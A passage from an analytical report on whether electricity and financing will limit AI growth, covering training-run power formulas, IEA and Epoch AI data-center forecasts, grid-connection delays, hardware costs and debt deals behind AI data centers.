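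Bhardwaj and colleagues use system dynamics, a method best known from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the world economy. An analyst draws the important quantities in a system, uses arrows to connect those that affect each other, and looks for loops. In a reinforcing loop, a change feeds itself. For example, better models attract investment, which pays for larger models, which perform better still. A balancing loop counteracts the change. Their main diagram of AI has six reinforcing loops, including competition and hype, and only one balancing loop, for the limits on making models larger.

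A system like this normally grows until it reaches its carrying capacity, the largest size its surroundings can support, and then levels off. The textbook equation for its growth rate is rx(1 − x/K), where x is the size of the system, r its initial growth rate and K the carrying capacity. Overshoot and collapse can happen if x also affects K, because the system's activity damages whatever supports it. If K drops below x, x then shrinks.

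Bhardwaj and colleagues apply the pattern to training data and to nature. AI-written text fills the web, and models trained on it get worse. Wordfreq, a project that tracked how often people use each word, closed in 2024 because of such text. Data centers also add to emissions, air pollution and the use of fresh water. New power plants relieve the immediate shortage, but they make the industry dependent on still more power and distract it from the better remedy, "frugal AI", in which researchers aim to use resources efficiently instead of reaching top performance. A more radical version would set a level of performance that is good enough and stop there. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't discuss successor hardware, but their objection to new power plants would presumably apply to it too.

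A diagram of loops can show how a collapse might happen and where a policy could interrupt it, but not that a collapse is likely, because the arrows have no numbers. Growth would level off harmlessly if K recovered faster than AI wore it down, and the paper estimates neither rate. It says that even the strength of the rebound effect "needs to be established". The 1972 report, by contrast, ran its loops as a computer model.

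The evidence on data so far weakens the argument. Patel and Han found that public datasets kept getting more useful through 2025, and OpenAI's models have improved faster since then. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that all data centers together cause less than 1 percent of global carbon dioxide emissions, so AI alone seems unlikely to cause an ecological collapse, though fast growth could change that.

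A more basic difficulty is that environmental damage won't stop AI if nobody makes the companies pay for it, which is why Bhardwaj and colleagues draw no arrow from the damage back to AI's growth. The damage will fall on other people instead. That seems a better reason for restraint than the prospect of collapse, and it would hold even if AI could keep growing forever. Nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in Memphis neighborhoods after xAI installed gas turbines there, according to Ostrovsky. During a drought in Uruguay, Google planned a data center there that would use as much water as 55,000 people. An investigation cited by Bhardwaj and colleagues found that four technology companies received $800 million in tax breaks for data centers that created 837 permanent jobs.

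Restraint is also hard to organize. Individuals can do little, since an American household would have to send over 400 messages a day to a free chatbot to add 1 percent to its electricity use. A company that held back alone would fall behind its competitors, so several would have to agree or a government would have to make them. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits on pretraining, for reasons of safety rather than energy. According to Lorica, Anthropic replied that labs would then try to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A cap on data center power would be harder to get around, but it would also reward whoever had the most efficient chips, which would strengthen the case for developing them.

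### Where the views part

Some of this is a disagreement about values, such as how much weight to give people who live near a gas turbine. Much of the rest turns on facts:

- **How soon can money buy more power?** If companies can add tens of gigawatts within a few years by paying more, efficiency is worth little more than the electricity it saves. If they can't, efficient chips become valuable at almost any price.
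- **How long will investors pay?** The price argument needs them to continue. If they stop, only hardware that is cheaper to buy will help.
- **How much can digital silicon still improve?** Specialized chips might offer another tenfold or another thousandfold, and a successor has to beat whatever they reach.
- **Do the alternatives save energy as whole machines?** Large savings on one operation may mostly disappear once engineers add memory, signal conversion and cooling.
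- **When could a successor be on sale?** Sixfold a year in software, if it lasts, would change what the hardware has to do several times over during a ten-year development project.
- **Would algorithms keep improving on a fixed stock of chips?** If they would, software can replace new hardware. If the best ideas need ever larger experiments, it can't.
- **How strongly does use respond to a lower price?** An ε well below 1 would make efficiency a way to save energy, and one well above 1 would leave only limits on demand.
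- **Can experts tell early which candidates will fail?** Funding several is cheap if the weak ones reveal themselves at the $100 million stage, and expensive if they don't.

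## Whether electricity will limit AI growth

The average power of a training run depends on how much computing the run needs, how efficiently the site does it, and how long it takes:

P = C / (F × T)

C is the training compute in FLOP, F is the number of useful FLOP the whole site performs per joule, and T is the duration of the run in seconds. The run uses C / F joules of energy, however long it takes.

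### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a company wants to do 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Its chips have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and reach 40 percent of that in practice. Each chip uses 1,750 watts, including its share of the power for memory, networking and cooling.

- Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Divided by 1,750 watts, that is about 2.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule.
- The run therefore takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 120 gigawatt-hours (GWh).
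- Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the average power is 56 MW.
- At 1,750 watts each, the company needs about 32,000 chips.

The chip in this example is roughly NVIDIA's H100. GPUs use about 40 percent of the power in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI, so the chip uses about 700 of the 1,750 watts and the other equipment uses the rest.

To finish in 30 days instead, the company would need three times as many chips and 169 MW of power, but the same total energy. Newer chips reduce both the power and the energy needed. The 35 GWh run on Rubin GPUs described earlier would need 16 MW if it took 90 days.

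The formula fits at least one real run reasonably well. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, wrote with Epoch AI, xAI trained Grok 3 with roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using at least 100,000 H100s at a Memphis site with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 such chips would need 116 days, and EPRI reports that the longest runs now exceed 100 days. The site took about 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand, so a load that is negligible nationally can still be significant for a city.

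### Forecasts for the largest run

The same formula works for growth rates. If compute grows fourfold in a year while efficiency and run length each grow by a quarter, power grows by a factor of 4 / (1.25 × 1.25), or about 2.6. EPRI and Epoch AI used this formula to forecast the power of the largest training run in 2030. The table shows the yearly growth factors their assumptions imply.

| Case | Compute | Efficiency | Run length | Power |
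|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent past | 4.2 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 2.2 |
| Forecast with larger gains in efficiency and run length | 4.2 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 2.3 |
| Forecast with smaller gains | 4.2 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 2.9 |

The top row uses the middle of EPRI's historical range for growth in run length, which is 25 to 50 percent a year. The resulting 2.2-fold yearly growth in power agrees with EPRI's direct estimate for 2018 to 2025, based on the power of the clusters companies had used. Power grew somewhat faster in the most recent step, about 2.6-fold a year, from 22 MW for OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 to 150 MW for Grok 3 two years later.

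Power grows faster in the forecasts mainly because companies can't keep making training runs longer. If run length kept growing by 37 percent a year, a 100-day run in 2025 would become a 16-month run in 2030, and the model would be out of date before the company finished it. EPRI therefore assumes run length will grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, companies will have to make up the difference with larger clusters.

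From this, Epoch AI concludes that the largest run in 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW), the 10th to 90th percentile range of its forecast. The high end is four times the low end because it reflects growth of 2.9 times a year instead of 2.2, compounded over five years. Both ends imply a starting point of about 80 MW in 2025, the trend value for that year, though xAI's site was already nearly twice that size.

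The upper end of the 4 to 16 GW range is less certain. Epoch AI notes that a company that can't make its training runs any longer might accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters. Epoch AI also didn't model in detail whether anyone could supply the power, and says this much growth may not be feasible by 2030. The range is therefore an estimate of how much power companies will want if their habits continue.

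Growth since then has stayed close to the lower end. By Epoch AI's count, the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year. The record for computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, or grows about 3.3 times a year. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per unit of power rises 43 percent a year, close to the usual estimate for AI chips. Still, a data center's capacity is only an upper limit on the training run inside it, since the site may also be answering requests or running experiments.

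### If training runs are smaller than outsiders think

Kaplan's statement that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP is hard to reconcile with these forecasts. If the largest runs had grown 4.2-fold a year from Grok 3, they would have reached nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, about fifty times that threshold. A 90-day run below 10²⁶ FLOP needs less than 56 MW, even on H100s.

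Whether outsiders are wrong about the level of training compute or its growth rate matters a lot. If frontier runs have always used a tenth of the compute outsiders assume, the power forecast for 2030 falls from 4–16 GW to 0.4–1.6 GW, because power is proportional to compute. But with power growing 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, runs would still reach the original figures two to three years later. If training compute has instead started to grow only twofold a year, while efficiency improves by 40 percent a year and run length grows by 15 percent, power grows by just 24 percent a year. A run that drew 80 MW in 2025 would then draw about 235 MW in 2030, which a large utility could supply without much trouble.

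Kaplan's remark can't settle which of these is more accurate, because it covers only most of one company's models and leaves out the largest run anywhere. It also barely affects EPRI's estimate of the historical trend in power, which is based on hardware that companies had disclosed. xAI did install 100,000 GPUs in Memphis, whatever results it got from them.

Smaller final runs wouldn't necessarily mean smaller data centers either. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference each use roughly a third of AI's power. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs account for less than a quarter of research and development compute spending, according to a chart in Ostrovsky's overview. A company that needs less compute for its final run can use the spare capacity to run more experiments or serve more customers.

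### The energy used to answer a request

Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A 10-watt light bulb uses more than that in five minutes.

At the training example's 2.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, a reply of about 10¹⁴ FLOP would use roughly 0.12 watt-hours. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours is five times higher, which seems plausible because it also covers development, and because chips do less arithmetic per joule when they generate one token at a time, since they spend so much of that time reading weights.

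*Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an April 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives a similar impression. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1 percent of what data centers use now. 4 TWh a year is enough for 18 billion queries a day at 0.6 watt-hours each. All these numbers are estimates rather than meter readings, and the IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

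Reasoning, video generation and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple queries. A reasoning model writes a lot of intermediate text before it answers, and every token requires another pass through the model. An agent repeatedly opens files, runs commands and uses the results to pick its next step, so one instruction can set off hundreds of calls to the model, often with a lot of text to process in each. A video generator has to produce many frames and typically refines them over many steps.

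These multiples make the energy of a typical chatbot message a poor guide to how much electricity AI will need in 2030. ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users. If a billion people each sent ten simple messages a day, the chips would need about 250 MW on average, less than the power used by two sites like xAI's first one in Memphis. If a tenth as many people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, and each task took a thousand times the energy of a message, the chips would need 25 GW.

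The IEA says that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year as software and chips improved. Yet AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If both figures are right, and inference kept roughly the same share of the total, these data centers did about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks like those of 2024. Major providers reported only three times as many active users, so the average user received about five times as much work, through more or harder requests.

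A tenfold gain in efficiency and a 50 percent rise in energy use give an ε of about 1.2 in the formula for the rebound effect, slightly above the break-even value of 1. This estimate is very rough and doesn't isolate how people respond to price, because the models also became more capable during the year and would have attracted more use at the old price.

### How much electricity data centers may use by 2030

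The IEA estimates that all data centers together used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 55 GW on average. Their consumption grew by 17 percent from 2024, while world electricity demand grew by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency projects that data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of world demand, and that consumption by AI-focused data centers will triple by then.

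Tripling in five years means growing by about 25 percent a year, half the rate of 2025. The IEA expects shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment to hold companies back, and thinks these shortages have made the faster-growth scenarios for the next few years less likely. It sees more room for growth after 2030, once suppliers have had time to expand.

The *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on November 19, projects that data centers will use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario (IEA, *The Stated Policies Scenario*, 2026; Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). That is 5 percent more than the agency's figure from seven months earlier, a small change for a forecast like this.

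The agency also uses satellite images to follow construction at 93 large AI sites. Their projected capacity is around 50 GW, according to Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. That is roughly the peak electricity demand of the United Kingdom. The images indicate that data center capacity grew tenfold in two years, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

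Epoch AI's numbers are harder to reconcile with the IEA's. It estimates that AI data centers worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If they ran at full power for a year, they would use 263 TWh, more than half of the IEA's figure for all data centers. In August 2025, Epoch AI considered more than 100 GW plausible by 2030. At full power, 100 GW would use 876 TWh a year, leaving very little of the IEA's 2030 total for video streaming, cloud storage and everything else.

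Some of the gap comes from the difference between capacity and use. Operators fill a data center with servers gradually, and they often reserve a larger grid connection than they need at first. The 30 GW figure is also for the end of the year, while the IEA's covers the whole year. But part of the gap probably reflects a real disagreement about how fast companies can build.

The starting capacity is uncertain too. EPRI and Epoch AI put American AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025 and assumed that this was half the world's total, which implies 10 GW worldwide. By the end of the year, Epoch AI's worldwide estimate was 30 GW. Capacity can't have tripled in a few months, so the earlier figure was presumably too low or left something out. Horton's projection of 50 GW in the United States by 2030 starts from the same 5 GW. If the country already had half of the 30 GW, it could reach 50 GW by growing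 only 27 percent a year. Ostrovsky more recently projected 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, not far below the 120 GW that American industry used on average in 2025.

### Waiting for a grid connection

Epoch AI finds that companies can turn empty land into a working data center in under two years. Grids expand more slowly, and planners now have far more applications than they can handle. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centers could together require 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. The World Energy Outlook found that planned projects in some of the main growth markets would also exceed current local peak demand if developers built them all.

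The IEA expects some of the projects requesting power to fail, and even the successful ones may take years to use the power requested. Utilities have trouble telling which projects are serious. If a utility plans for every request, it may build power lines for customers who never arrive and leave other customers to pay for them, but planning for too little delays the serious projects.

It is hard to tell how much of the recent rise in electricity prices comes from real demand and how much from forecasts of demand. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, and that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some industry observers blame poor forecasts by the regional grid organization rather than the electricity data centers used. Prices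 rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

The flexible grid connections described earlier, which the IEA calls non-firm, can shorten the wait, and batteries make them easier to accept. A 1 GW site that has to leave the grid for four hours could keep running with 4 GWh of storage. Data centers also have a reason to buy batteries to smooth their load. The chips in a training run work in step and then pause together to exchange results, so the load of an AI data center can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. The IEA thinks data centers could have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030, and one operator has already signed up for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous record. Batteries let a site avoid using the grid during the worst hours of the year, but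 because they don't generate power, they can't carry it through a week in which the region is short of electricity.

Local opposition can also delay data centers. The IEA notes that communities increasingly oppose them over electricity prices and the environment. A local moratorium on new sites can block a project where a grid connection was available, even though it doesn't reduce the country's electricity supply. The developer then has to find another site and probably join the back of another connection queue.

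### Generating power on site

A company that doesn't want to wait for the grid can build its own power plant next to the chips. xAI relied on gas generators in Memphis while it waited for the grid to supply the full 300 MW for its expanded site. Many American developers now plan something similar, often on a much larger scale.

On-site gas plants have to be larger than the load they serve. On a grid, hundreds of power stations back each other up, so the failure of one hardly matters. A data center that relies on its own plant needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance, and enough flexibility to follow sudden swings in load. The IEA calculates that on-site gas capacity must exceed demand by 30 to 70 percent to be reliable, so a 1 GW data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators.

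The added cost of on-site gas probably wouldn't stop anyone. On the H100 figures from the previous section, a company should be willing to pay up to five times the normal electricity price before it leaves its chips idle. The bigger problem is getting turbines. Supply was already tight, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025. Each gigawatt of off-grid data center requires 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generating equipment, which utilities are also waiting for, so on-site gas eases the shortage of grid connections but worsens the shortage of turbines. The IEA doubts that on-site gas will be a faster way to power data centers at scale.

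The evidence so far supports some caution. Satellite images indicate that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned American sites with their own gas plants. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. If that figure is the generators' total capacity, they can reliably serve a smaller load, perhaps 9 to 21 GW. SemiAnalysis's more confident forecast rests partly on other kinds of generator, which a count of turbine orders leaves out.

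Other sources of power will mostly take longer. Technology companies signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025. They also have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. But these agreements commit the parties to little, and the IEA still describes the reactors as a technology that AI could help commercialize.

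### Training across several sites

The largest power plant in the United States can generate around 7 GW, while the largest training run could need 10 GW by 2030 if trends continue. No single site could easily supply that, but a company can spread its chips across several sites.

In the simplest arrangement, every site holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text. After each step, the sites exchange the adjustments they have calculated, average them, and continue from the same updated parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, one full set of adjustments is 2 trillion bytes, which a link carrying 10 trillion bits per second would take 1.6 seconds to send. Distance adds very little to this, since light in a glass fiber covers 50 miles in about 0.4 milliseconds and 3,000 kilometers in about 15, so the main requirement is bandwidth.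 Sites can reduce the bandwidth they need by exchanging adjustments less often, but their copies of the model then diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, and EPRI reports successful synchronization between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. Epoch AI has worked out an example of a 10 GW training run split among a dozen sites over thousands of kilometers. Each site would need about 830 MW, less than the 1.7 GW that Meta plans for the first phase of one data center in early 2028. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they try to spread training this widely, presumably because one large site is simpler to run.

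Inference is easier to spread out than training because each request can go to whichever data center has spare capacity. A company could keep its best-connected sites for training and use many smaller ones to answer requests.

Splitting a training run across sites helps when one local grid can't deliver enough power. It wouldn't help if the whole country were short of power, because a dozen sites would still need 10 GW between them, plus a little for the links.

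### A shortage of energy or a delay in delivering it

The two problems call for different remedies. If the world can't generate enough electricity for AI, the only remedies are to build more power plants, make computing more efficient or do less of it. If there is enough electricity but utilities can't get it to the right places in time, AI companies can wait, move, bring their own generators or agree to switch off at peak times.

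Through 2030, the evidence points clearly to a delay. In the IEA's April projection, data centers add 465 TWh over five years. If their 950 TWh in 2030 is 3 percent of world demand, the world will be using about 32,000 TWh by then, and 3 percent growth in 2025 was an increase of roughly 800 TWh. So the world added more electricity demand in that one year than data centers are likely to add in five, and it managed to supply it. Katti and colleagues' claim that global energy production can't keep up with computing doesn't fit these numbers. (Some of the new supply will be dirty. According to 金融界, the IEA expects data centers' carbon emissions to rise by 70 percent by 2030, mostly because of gas and coal plants.)

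Investors seem to agree. The IEA examined share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found that energy companies had not generally benefited, because AI accounts for too little of the sector's business. The firms whose value had become more closely tied to AI included makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, some nuclear companies and energy startups. If investors expected AI to make electricity scarce, owners of ordinary power stations should have gained too.

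Equipment is also in short supply inside data centers. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027. A rack the size of a refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Such racks need new transformers and power electronics, and some of the materials for these come from a few suppliers, notably in China.

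The delays haven't stopped growth. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center project, had 0.3 GW running at its site in Abilene, Texas, in April 2026, although EPRI had described a plan for 1.2 GW there by the end of that year. Six other Stargate sites were under construction, and Epoch AI projects more than 9 GW across all the sites by 2029. A shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips is also holding companies back. The IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027, and faster grid connections won't help data centers that lack chips.

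But national averages can hide serious local problems. A region where planned data centers would need more power than the current peak demand can run short of generating capacity, and neither spare power elsewhere nor a longer connection queue will fix that. Utilities there need new plants as well as new lines. The IEA's view that supply could loosen after 2030 also depends on manufacturers expanding, which they may be slow to do if they suspect the boom won't last.

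The case for an actual shortage of energy is stronger in the longer run. SCSP warned that by 2040 computing could need more energy than the world generates. The whole world is likely to use 32,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, and data centers 950 TWh. Data centers' use would have to grow by 42 percent a year to reach 32,000 TWh by 2040, and by then the world will probably be generating a good deal more than that. If their use grew by 14 percent a year, the rate the IEA projects for the late 2020s, it would reach about 3,600 TWh in 2040, a large amount that the world could probably still supply. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers did grow faster than 42 percent in 2025, but from a much smaller base.

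A more efficient chip would therefore be most valuable in the next few years, while grid connections are scarce, and again in the 2030s if demand grows closer to 42 percent a year than to 14 percent.

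## Whether the spending can continue

Even if companies can get electricity by paying more or waiting, someone still has to pay for the chips and buildings. The IEA put the capital expenditure of the largest technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise another 75 percent in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Together, five of these companies now spend more than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas.

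Company results since then fit the forecast. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion in capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion in January's forecasts. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely that year.

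Spending totals differ because analysts count different things. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports that FactSet's estimate for 2026 is nearly $800 billion because it includes finance leases and customer prepayments. Some of the money also has little to do with AI. Amazon spent $79 billion in the third quarter, of which $51 billion went to its cloud business. Epoch AI uses a narrower measure and finds that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

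### The cost of one gigawatt

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, gives a breakdown by the research firm Bernstein. A gigawatt of AI data center using NVIDIA's GB200 systems costs about $35 billion:

- GPUs take 39 percent, or nearly $14 billion.
- Networking takes 13 percent, or about $4.5 billion.
- Mechanical and electrical systems take almost a third. The largest items are generators and turbines (6 percent of the total), transformers (5 percent) and backup power supplies (4 percent).
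- Ordinary processors take 3 percent and storage little more than 1 percent. The building and other server parts presumably account for most of what is left.

The newer Rubin systems cost more. Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, reports an estimate by Young Liu, chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. The $47 billion includes 3,557 server racks at $9.1 million each, or $32.4 billion, which leaves $14.6 billion for everything else. Epoch AI estimates a similar split, $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the rest, but for a gigawatt of server power. Per gigawatt of power for the whole site, including cooling and other overheads, its total is closer to $30 billion, so estimates that look far apart sometimes describe sites of different sizes.

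### The cost of running it for a year

To compare the hardware with the electricity, the capital cost has to become a yearly cost. If investors want a return r and the equipment lasts n years, the owner has to earn this fraction of the purchase price every year:

r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

It works like the payment on a mortgage. A cost model from Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building and its equipment, which last longer. The model prices electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of industrial prices in the states where developers are building data centers. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh. With Foxconn's prices, the yearly cost comes to:

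| Item | Purchase price | Yearly fraction | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server racks | $32.4 billion | 0.24 | $7.8 billion |
| Building, power equipment and the rest | $14.6 billion | 0.13 | $1.9 billion |
| Electricity | | | $0.7 billion |
| Total | $47 billion | | $10.4 billion |

Electricity is 7 percent of the total. It would be 12 percent at Bernstein's price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI's own total is $8.5 billion, of which electricity is again about 7 percent. That total is for GB200 systems at a site that draws less than its full power on average.

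A successor chip that did the same work for the same price but used no electricity would therefore save 7 percent directly. It would also need far fewer transformers, generators and cooling systems, but even if the whole second row of the table disappeared, the saving would be only 25 percent. A successor that halved the power used for the same work would save about half of that, or 13 percent.

Companies can already save more by buying from suppliers other than NVIDIA. NVIDIA's gross profit accounts for about 29 percent of spending on AI data centers in Bernstein's analysis, and racks with custom digital chips such as Google's TPUs cut the capital cost by about 19 percent. NVIDIA could also lower its prices a long way before it lost money on a chip, so a successor that competes on cost has to beat the much lower price NVIDIA could charge if it had to.

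Where power is rationed, the benefit of a more efficient chip is instead what customers will pay for the extra computing it allows on the same grid connection. Elsewhere, a successor needs to lower the hardware cost in the first row of the table, by being cheaper to make or by doing more work per dollar of hardware.

### The cost of a training run

The table also gives a way to estimate the cost of training a model. With 72 GPUs in each rack, Foxconn's site holds about 256,000, so one GPU costs roughly $40,600 a year, or $4.60 an hour if it runs constantly. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at half of Rubin's peak speed takes 14 million GPU-hours, so it costs about $65 million.

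Older chips are cheaper per hour but much slower. An H100 bought for $35,000 costs roughly $1.50 an hour, including its share of the building and electricity. Training xAI's Grok 3 took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 280 million H100-hours on the earlier assumptions, or a little over $400 million. This estimate excludes networking, so the real cost was probably higher.

The cost of a current frontier run is uncertain because estimates of its size differ. If the trend from Grok 3 had continued, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and cost over $3 billion on Rubin GPUs. Kaplan said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that many of its runs cost less than $100 million.

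Experiments cost more than the final training run. If the final run takes less than a quarter of research and development computing, as Epoch AI found at three developers, a $65 million run comes with at least $195 million of experiments and abandoned models. But even a total of $260 million is small compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A company in this position could easily pay for its next training run, but it may find it hard to pay for a rapidly growing stock of hardware for experiments and for serving customers.

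### Cash from the companies' own business

Until recently, the big cloud companies paid for their data centers mostly out of what they earned. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. Their cash capital expenditure grew about 70 percent a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests anything, grew about 23 percent. If these trends continue, capital expenditure will equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter depending on where the fit starts.

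The companies reached roughly that point on schedule. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than they brought in that quarter. On Epoch AI's trends, Alphabet and Meta would have reached that point in 2027, so both were early, though Alphabet also paid a European fine and built up an inventory of TPUs to sell. Over the preceding twelve months, the four companies he tracks had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

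All five companies in Epoch AI's analysis are still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over the years it is used. Alphabet gives its servers a useful life of six years, so a $60,000 server lowers its profit by $10,000 a year, even though Alphabet pays the full $60,000 at the start. A company can therefore report healthy profits for several years after it has begun to depend on outside money.

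In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), S&P Global Ratings expects this dependence to last a while. It covers the same five companies plus SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and projects negative free operating cash flow for all six in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. S&P generally assumes that revenue growth will speed up and spending growth will slow in 2028.

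### Money from outside

Outside investors have been willing to fund the companies so far. By June 2026, the five companies had raised $255 billion by issuing shares and bonds, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). (Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies.) The $255 billion is about a third of what they expected to spend in the year, $750 billion. The Decoder reports that Alphabet alone raised $85 billion in equity.

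Some obligations don't appear in these totals. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and has another $152 billion in leases that haven't started and other obligations. Together these come to more than five times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. According to Jones (2026), in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*, S&P thinks the largest companies probably also have AI-related liabilities that outsiders don't know about. S&P's analyst is particularly concerned about implicit guarantees, where a large company in effect promises to cover a smaller partner's debts.

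AI developers such as Anthropic couldn't borrow this much by themselves, so their suppliers help. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows one such deal:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems for five years.
2. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investment funds and banks, buys the racks as they arrive, and repays the lenders from Anthropic's lease payments.
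3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits when Google deploys more TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange for the racks to be sold.
4. If that isn't enough, Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Most of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without support pays 8.5 percent. On the $24 billion in the main supported group, the difference comes to $660 million a year, although part of it is because that group's lenders are also repaid first. Google similarly supports another $15.2 billion of loans for five data centers that will house Anthropic's hardware.

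Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan, yet investors lent it nearly $50 billion. Some accepted only Anthropic's promise and the racks as security. The firms involved hope to finance more than 20 GW the same way by 2028.

These deals are vulnerable because everything backing the loans depends on demand for AI. If demand fell far enough for Anthropic to miss its payments, used racks would probably be hard to sell, and Broadcom's own sales would be falling just as it had to pay. *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报*, an article by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, reports a similar warning from S&P about default spreading between connected companies. It also notes that none of the six largest spenders has published its return on AI investment, so S&P's credit ratings rest on the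 assumption that the companies know what they are doing.

### How fast chips lose value

Everyone in these deals is taking a risk on how long chips stay useful. In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site, the yearly cost is about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. No plausible change in the price of electricity would affect the yearly cost nearly as much.

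Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, an analysis for Goldman Sachs, put the usual estimate of an AI chip's useful life at four to six years and consider it the most important assumption in any forecast of total AI investment. NVIDIA now releases a new design every year, and a much better chip can make an old one uneconomic long before it breaks. But companies can move old chips to less demanding work, and rental prices for the A100 and H100, two older NVIDIA models, are still high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more.

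Those prices may depend heavily on the present shortage. Customers who can't get enough computing will rent almost any chip, but if supply caught up, prices for old chips could drop quickly. A successor that did the same work at a much lower cost would have the same effect, so anyone who had lent against several years of GPU lease payments would have reason to worry.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more nervous in the fall of 2026. In July, S&P had already cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above junk, because of its heavy spending on AI and its uncertain path to profit. By October, bonds from companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had been losing value for weeks because investors thought these companies were borrowing too aggressively, according to 财联社's *标普：科技巨头，还有大量未披露AI负债* (2026). Shares then fell too, and in the third week of October the Nasdaq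 Composite, which includes many technology companies, had its steepest one-day drop since June.

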